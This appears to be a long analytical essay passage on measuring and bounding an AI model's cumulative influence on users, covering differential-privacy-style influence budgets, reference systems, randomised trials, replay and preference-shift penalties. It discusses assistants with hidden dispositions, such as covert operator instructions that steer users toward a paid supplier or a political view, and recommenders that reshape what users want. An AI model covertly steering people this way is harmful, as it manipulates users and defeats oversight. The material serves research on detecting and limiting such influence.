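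Privacy researchers faced a similar problem. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. According to the online notes *Differential Privacy*, Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard. Composition bounds, which limit the total information released over many answers, also exist for language models, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) shows that enforcing them makes the models less useful.

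An influence budget could exempt changes in belief that the evidence justifies, but then someone would have to decide what the evidence justified in each of 10,000 answers. That is at least as hard as reviewing the answers, which the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A budget for a hidden disposition

Differential privacy avoids Dalenius's problem by limiting the difference that one record makes, rather than everything that people learn. The second kind of influence budget similarly limits the difference made by a hidden disposition, such as a preference for suppliers that pay the operator a commission. It compares the assistant with a reference system that lacks the disposition, just as differential privacy compares two neighbouring databases. Each answer must be almost equally likely from both systems, whatever the user has asked and heard before. The assistant's answers can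 then be as informative as the reference system's.

The theorem that Rogers and colleagues use fits this idea well. They describe a game in which a hidden switch determines which of two neighbouring databases the answers come from. In each round, a questioner chooses what to ask based on everything learned so far. Composition theorems limit how much the switch can change the probability of any complete record of the game, however the questioner chooses the questions. In the influence version, the switch determines whether the assistant has the disposition, and the questioner is the user.

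The theorem allows each question to depend on earlier answers, so it covers feedback loops and memory. It also covers suggested questions if the budget includes them as outputs. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* extends such results to interleaved sessions, such as when someone uses an assistant on her phone and her laptop at the same time.

Post-processing then extends the guarantee to the rest of her life. The disposition can affect her resignation, her choice of evening class or a move abroad only through the answers she receives. If every history of answers is almost equally likely with and without the disposition, so is every later event that depends on those answers. (If her friends use the same assistant and pass on its advice, the budget has to count their answers too.)

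If the disposition made her much more likely to resign, her resignation would be evidence about which system she had been using. It can't be better evidence than the full set of answers she received, because the disposition could affect her only through those answers. So if an auditor could not detect the disposition from her entire history, it can't greatly change the chance of any event in her life.

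The lean in the Hull electrician's case fails this test. His adviser favoured Canada 52% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.041 for each answer. He had a 65% chance of detecting the lean, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, so it could in principle raise the chance of some event in his life from 5% to 65%.

With an ε of 0.01, the adviser could favour one of two equally good options at most 50.5% of the time. With an ε of 0.001, the limit is 50.05%.

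This budget limits only steering by the chosen disposition. The purchasing desk could still come to depend on one packaging supplier because of an early accident, as in the urn, if that accident would have been just as likely with the reference system.

### Choosing the reference system

The guarantee depends on the reference system. If an operator has added a hidden instruction, as Velez and colleagues did in their basic income experiment, the natural reference is the same assistant without that instruction. A disposition learned in training is harder to remove. A developer could train a second model without the suspect data or rewards, but that model would also differ in many unrelated ways.

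A reference can also have the same fault as the assistant, for example if both flatter their users. A developer that chose its own reference could therefore get a very good score by picking a model closely related to its assistant. It would be better for an outside body to choose the reference, but that body would need access to both models and a reason to prefer one reference over another.

An even more basic objection is that someone with a good reference system could use it instead of the assistant, and its answers would use none of the budget. A budget is useful only if the assistant has some advantage over the reference, such as being more capable. But the test compares whole answers, so it doesn't distinguish a better answer from a biased one. If a trusted older model would almost never suggest the right cause of the rash and the assistant usually does, the improvement exceeds the limit.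 The second version of the budget then has the same problem as the first.

It works best when the two systems are equally capable and differ in one known way. The commission on packaging is a good example because a developer can remove the instruction that favours the distant supplier and leave the rest of the assistant unchanged.

### Long answers and very small limits

A limit of 0.001 is easier to imagine for a choice between two suppliers than for a page of advice. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a 300-word answer has about 400 of them. Under basic composition, each token would need an ε of at most 0.0000025 to guarantee that the whole answer stays within 0.001.

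Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree so closely. Suppose their probabilities for a typical token differ by only 1%, in random directions. Over 400 tokens, the differences would typically add up to about 0.2, or 200 times the limit. Most of this might come from harmless habits, such as preferring "perhaps" to "maybe", but the test counts differences in wording as well as substance. No finite ε can cover an answer that only one of the two systems could give, so δ has to cover it.

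Privacy engineers avoid this difficulty because they choose the noise themselves and can calculate ε from its distribution. A developer does not choose a model's habits in this way, and testing is a poor substitute. By the same calculation as for the 52% lean, an auditor would need about 62,000 comparable answers to detect that a model chooses one of two options 50.5% of the time, and about 6.2 million to detect a rate of 50.05%. Auditors also cannot test every possible history, although the limit has to hold for all of them.

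Deliberate randomness could help with some decisions. If twelve evening classes fit the woman's shifts equally well, the assistant could pick three at random, and its dispositions would not affect which three she saw. The purchasing software could do the same with suppliers whose price and delivery times match. This protects only the selection, because the assistant's description of a class can still make it sound more or less appealing. When the options are not equally good, a random draw will also sometimes leave out the best one.

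### How loose the totals are

The total of 6.3 is an upper limit on influence, not an estimate of it, and it is higher than necessary because the formula is loose. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible limit for answers that all have the same ε, which is about 4.9 here. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended the result to answers with different values of ε and argued that constant-factor differences like this one can matter a great deal in practice.

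A larger part comes from reducing the guarantee to a single number. Regehr and colleagues explain that, as small answers accumulate, telling the two systems apart becomes about as hard as telling apart two bell curves with different averages. For 10,000 answers, the averages are about 1 standard deviation apart if ε is 0.01 for each answer, and about 0.1 if ε is 0.001.

Suppose the woman would have a 20% chance of resigning at some point if she used the reference system. The table gives the highest chance that each method allows if she uses the assistant instead.

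| ε for each answer | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Bell-curve calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 34% | 23% |

For an ε of 0.001, the disposition could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points to her chance of resigning, which many people would consider a meaningful guarantee. For 0.01, it could add as much as 36 points. The effect would be this large only if every answer leaned as far as the limit allows and her decision depended on the answers in the most sensitive way possible. A real person who skims the answers and talks to her sister would presumably be influenced much less.

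The totals also treat all 10,000 answers alike, although a preference for leaving a job has little to do with an answer about bus times. Suppose only the 600 or so questions about what to do in her personal life have an ε of 0.01, and the two systems give identical answers to the rest. The total then falls from 5.8 to about 1.3 by Whitehouse and colleagues' formula. Nobody knows in advance when she will ask those 600 questions, and earlier answers may lead to more of them, so this kind of accounting needs a filter. Someone must also be sure that the other 9,400 answers don't depend on the disposition.

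The information available to the accountant also matters. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, compare accounting that uses only rules fixed beforehand, accounting that also uses the methods chosen along the way, and accounting that uses the actual questions and answers. They prove that each added level of information can allow vastly more answers under the same guarantee. If an odometer doesn't use the actual answers, its reading can exceed the real loss by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

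To use an assistant's actual answers, a developer would have to calculate how likely each one was under both systems. This is sometimes possible with access to both models, though hidden reasoning before an answer makes it much harder. Taylor and colleagues warn that simply stopping when the actual loss reaches the limit can break the guarantee, because the decision to stop depends on the answers and can itself reveal something.

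### When the budget runs out

Suppose the woman has a total budget of 1, with a δ of one in a million. If each answer has an ε of 0.01, Whitehouse and colleagues' filter would allow 349 answers and then halt. At ten questions a day, she would reach the limit on the 35th day. If each answer has an ε of 0.001, the filter would allow about 34,900 answers, which would last more than nine years at the same rate.

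Halting is a poor policy for an assistant, though it is reasonable for a database, where an analyst can usually wait or collect new data. On the 36th day, the woman may ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a refusal could do more harm than any lean the budget was meant to control. She might also have used most of the budget on recipes. Steinke notes that dividing a privacy budget requires a value judgement about which parts of a system matter most. An influence budget would require a similar judgement about which of her questions deserve the assistant's best answers.

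The assistant could instead hand her over to the reference system, whose answers don't add to the total. She would still get help, perhaps of lower quality. The purchasing software could likewise go back to a plain list of suppliers sorted by price. Someone would have to ensure that the filter accounted for any effect of the disposition on when the handover happened.

Giving her a new budget every January would be more convenient, but it would not undo the effect of the old answers. By basic composition, three yearly budgets of 1 allow a total of 3, which could in principle raise a 20% chance of resigning to 96%. The same problem arises if she opens a second account or moves to another product built on the same model, because the model's disposition would be the same but a new counter would start from zero.

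## Measuring total influence over a long history

An influence budget would limit an assistant's effect in advance. The alternative is to let people use the assistant and estimate its influence afterwards. For the woman who asks ten questions a day, total influence after 1,000 days is the gap between her actual trajectory and the one she would have followed under the baseline. Nobody observes the baseline trajectory, so researchers have to estimate it from data on other people or predict it with a model.

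### Taking assistants away

The simplest design is to take assistants away from some people, chosen at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD). The groups did not detectably differ in time spent working or in general well-being.

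The study included only people willing to stop using assistants for $40 a week, which probably left out those who rely on them most. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and some may have felt less lonely because they expected to.

Blocking an assistant for two weeks also differs from never having had one, because the effects of its old answers remain. If the woman had changed jobs on its advice, she would still have the new job. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while hours of daily use made no difference. Effects that build up over years could produce this pattern, but the researchers could not randomly assign when people signed up. To measure the total influence, they would have to randomise people before their first question and follow them for years.

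Smaller studies can help describe the baseline. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which 11 frequent users in South Korea were asked to go without language models for four days and keep a diary. They wrote 200 entries. A study that small can't measure an average effect, but diaries can record what people do instead of using AI. In Zhao and colleagues' study, about 8% of the two-week group's written comments mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

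### Withholding or rearranging single answers

Researchers can also withhold one answer at a time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight decisions in about 15 minutes, and an AI system withheld its advice from some of them on some tasks. Participants recorded their own judgement before each message from the system, which gave a baseline for that decision. A firm could similarly have a purchasing clerk pick a supplier before the software displays its recommendation, then count how often she switches.

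After two years, this count of switches could be badly misleading. If the software has recommended one packaging supplier 300 times, the clerk may write down that supplier before she sees the screen. She would then never switch, so the firm would record no influence even though the software's influence was greatest then.

The same problem affects a much larger field test. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search. Over five months, 85 people made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result normally got 43% of clicks, but only 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. The extension added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, which was too short to notice, and early testers gave no sign of noticing the changes.

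The calculation assumes that the arrangement of one search does not affect what the user does in the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly to make this assumption reasonable. The assumption allows 85 people to provide tens of thousands of separate tests, but it also rules out influence that builds up from one search to the next.

Their experiment put into practice an idea from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, which defines a company's power over its users by how far it could move them:

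performative power = the largest average distance, over all the changes the company could make, between what users do now and what they would do after the change

Testing any one change gives a lower limit on total influence, because some untested change might move people further. Distances are never negative, so opposite shifts do not cancel when distances are averaged. If a change made half of all users 2 points more likely to emigrate and the other half 2 points less likely, the average shift would be zero but the average distance would be 2 points. An experiment could detect these opposite shifts only if researchers could tell the two halves apart.

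In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues show that personalisation increases performative power, and that competition and good alternatives reduce it. But performative power is an average over a population, and it describes what a company could do from a given moment, which may be far more than the company actually does.

### Replaying old questions

Replay is cheaper because it needs no new participants. A developer puts logged questions to a reference system and compares its answers with the original ones.

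Velez and colleagues used replay to write the hidden instruction for their eight-week experiment on basic income. They gave an assistant draft instructions, replayed the opening messages of real conversations to it, and counted how often it raised the subject. In the final test, on 100 new messages, it raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against. These short replays underestimated the gap in the first week of real use, when 29% of participants with the favourable version encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those with the unfavourable one.

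They also replayed 437 opening messages with an openly persuasive instruction. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. A developer can therefore use replay to quickly estimate how a change would affect its system's answers.

Putting the user's questions to a reference system can't show how its answers would have changed what the user asked next. Suppose the woman asked what bookkeepers earn because the assistant had suggested a bookkeeping class. If the reference system had suggested pottery, she might have asked where to buy clay, and she would never have asked it about bookkeepers. Only her opening message on the first day is certain to be the same in both histories, because her opening messages on later days may differ too.

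### Questionnaires, logs and simulated users

Researchers usually find out whether a person has changed by asking her the same questions again. Mitchell and colleagues list established questionnaires on loneliness, values, mental effort and dependence on technology that studies of assistants could use. They also want programs that estimate the same things from what people write to a chatbot, which would avoid constant surveys.

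Text-based measures need careful checking because a user who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed, and a measure developed mainly with Western users may misjudge others. Programs also have to account for the time between remarks.

Even a perfect questionnaire would track only the user's actual trajectory. The baseline has to come from the design of the study. Mitchell and colleagues compare three designs:

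| Design | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Isolates the effect of one feature | People drop out or behave differently when watched; most trials last weeks |
| Field study | Covers ordinary use by many people | Can't separate the assistant's effect from other events; companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Exposes nobody to harm | Behaviour becomes unrealistic over long periods; can't reveal risks missing from the training data |

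*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) is a field study of 900 Americans' browsing over a month. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. This suggests few people check the sources, but the study can't show what they would have read or believed without the summary, because nobody assigned the summaries at random.

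### Predicting and penalising changes in preferences

A model can stand in for a missing comparison group. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose, so that it can infer their preferences and how these change.
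2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a different recommender.
3. Compare the result with preferences that seem safe. They used the preferences people started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

They then trained one recommender only to maximise long-term engagement, and another to offer items that users would also value by the two safe standards. The table shows three measures of how much simulated users valued the items they chose.

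| Preferences used to judge the choices | Engagement only | With the safe standards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The preferences she started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences she would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender scored highest on the usual measure, but only because it had changed what its users wanted. Their choices had slightly negative value under their original preferences.

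These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers knew everyone's true preferences. When they trained an engagement-only recommender on the learned model instead, the model estimated that recommender's total score on the three measures at 7.17, about twice the true total of 3.36. The model still correctly ranked it as the worse recommender. The method also assumes a known rule for how people choose, which real users may not follow.

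The method would be harder to apply to an assistant. Random answers to a question about a rash would be useless as a baseline, so a developer would need a reference system instead. The safe standards also need to be chosen carefully. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system scored only against people's original preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing at all.

### Removing the incentive to change the user

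In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid deciding which changes are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what the system should want for it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train a system to ignore any reward it could gain by changing the delicate part.

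In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route 10, but someone is standing on the short route. An ordinary robot pushes that person into the river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long route.

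For an assistant, the delicate part could be the woman's preferences. Training would score its answers as if her preferences had developed under some default, so the assistant would gain nothing by making her easier to please. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for this kind of incentive, which is whether it would matter to the system's goal if the system could set her preferences separately from everything else its answer affects.

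This removes one reason for a system to steer people, but it doesn't measure influence and may not reduce it much. In a simulation of article recommendations, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. (Random recommendations are therefore not a baseline free of influence, which is also a problem for the method of penalising changes.)

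The training also requires designers to estimate how the user's preferences would have developed under the default, which nobody observes. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't provide this estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### How many people a trial needs

Random assignment remains the most reliable way to estimate average influence, but small effects require many people. The covert mentions of basic income moved opinions by 0.034 SD in eight weeks. For a simple trial with two equal groups, the calculation is:

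1. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n).
2. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times as large as that.
3. Setting 2.8 × √(2/n) equal to 0.034 gives an n of about 13,600.

Good measurements at the start reduce this number, because researchers can subtract differences that already existed. Velez and colleagues compared 1,154 people with 1,412 others. A simple comparison of that size would have a standard error of about 0.040 SD, but theirs was 0.018, mainly because they had measured each person's views on basic income up to six times beforehand. The required number is proportional to the square of the standard error, so this smaller error cuts it nearly fivefold.

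| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group, simple trial | People per group, with similar earlier measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 32,000 |

Even a trial with 2,800 people per group would be expensive. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 into their experiment, and 81% of those completed the final survey. At the same rates, ending with 2,800 people in each of two groups would take about 11 million invitations.

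A longer trial could need fewer people if effects accumulate. On the earlier assumption that 14% of each mention's effect never fades, the shift would reach about 0.17 SD after 1,000 days, and a simple trial could detect that with about 540 people per group. If everything faded at the weekly rate seen in the social media test, the shift would level off at 0.04 SD and the trial would probably miss it. A 1,000-day trial could therefore help settle whether small influences last, which an eight-week trial can't do however many people join.

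Participants could earn $6 a week for conversations and surveys. At that rate, a 1,000-day trial would cost about $860 a person, or a little over $900,000 in total. Keeping people in the trial might be harder than paying them. If 19% dropped out every eight weeks, only about 2% would remain at the end, though dropout usually slows over time. Earlier measurements would also help less, because people's views from three years ago are a poorer guide to their views today.

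### Why one person's total stays unknown

Random assignment can measure average influence because chance spreads break-ups, redundancies and changes of heart about evenly between large groups. A single user has no comparison group, so if she resigns after a bad year at work and hundreds of conversations about it with an AI system, no questionnaire can separate the effects of the two.

Suppose 30% of people with an assistant resign within 1,000 days, compared with 20% of a similar group with a reference system. The average influence is 10 percentage points. Perhaps the assistant caused 10% of people to resign and made no difference to the rest. But the figures would be the same if it caused all 30% to resign and stopped a different 20% from resigning. If the woman has resigned, the chance that the assistant caused her to do so could be anywhere from one in three to 100%.

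The purchasing desk can learn more about the AI's influence than the woman can, because it makes thousands of similar decisions. For a year, it could hide the recommendation on a random half of its 2,000 orders. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points in the favoured supplier's share. The result would probably understate the total influence, because clerks choosing without a recommendation would still remember earlier ones. The woman could try something similar with recipes, but not with her resignation, which is a single decision.

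Influence is also harder to measure when people use several assistants. If people in the comparison group ask a rival product the same questions, a trial measures only the difference between the two products' influence and misses any bias they share.

### The privacy cost of a ledger

Measuring an assistant's total influence on one user would require a record of what the user asked, what the assistant replied, what the user thought before and after, and what else was happening in their life, including their health, debts and quarrels with their manager. The same record would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steer them.

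Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share. They recommend letting participants revise their consent during a study and using privacy-preserving methods such as local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before it leaves their device.

Measuring an average across many people requires much less information than measuring one person's total. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' extension recorded the position of each click and the arrangement on the screen, but never what people searched for or which sites they visited. Noise can also protect survey answers, but a study that used the coin-tossing method described earlier for a yes-or-no question, with a quarter of the answers false, would need at least four times as many people as one without noise. Noise doesn't work for one person's total, because noise that hides her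 record also hides the result. She could keep the ledger on her own device, but it would still lack a baseline.

### Which accounts are feasible

Developers can already estimate the average effect of one design choice over a few weeks. For example, they could assign consenting users to an assistant with or without memory and survey both groups. Replay and paired prompts can help them decide which choices to test.

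A company could measure average influence over several years, but with limitations. If it had 1.2 billion weekly users, it would need only about 0.005% of them to form two groups of 32,000, enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD with good earlier measurements. The main difficulty would be the baseline, because a group that kept the same assistant for three years would end up with a much less capable one than the other group. The comparison would then mix the effects of better answers with those of any lean. The company could avoid this by updating both versions together and keeping just one difference between them, but it would then measure only the effect of that difference.

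No one can reliably measure an assistant's total influence on one person over several years. A developer could tell the woman how much its assistant had changed people like her on average, and how uncertain that figure was, but not whether she would have resigned without the assistant.
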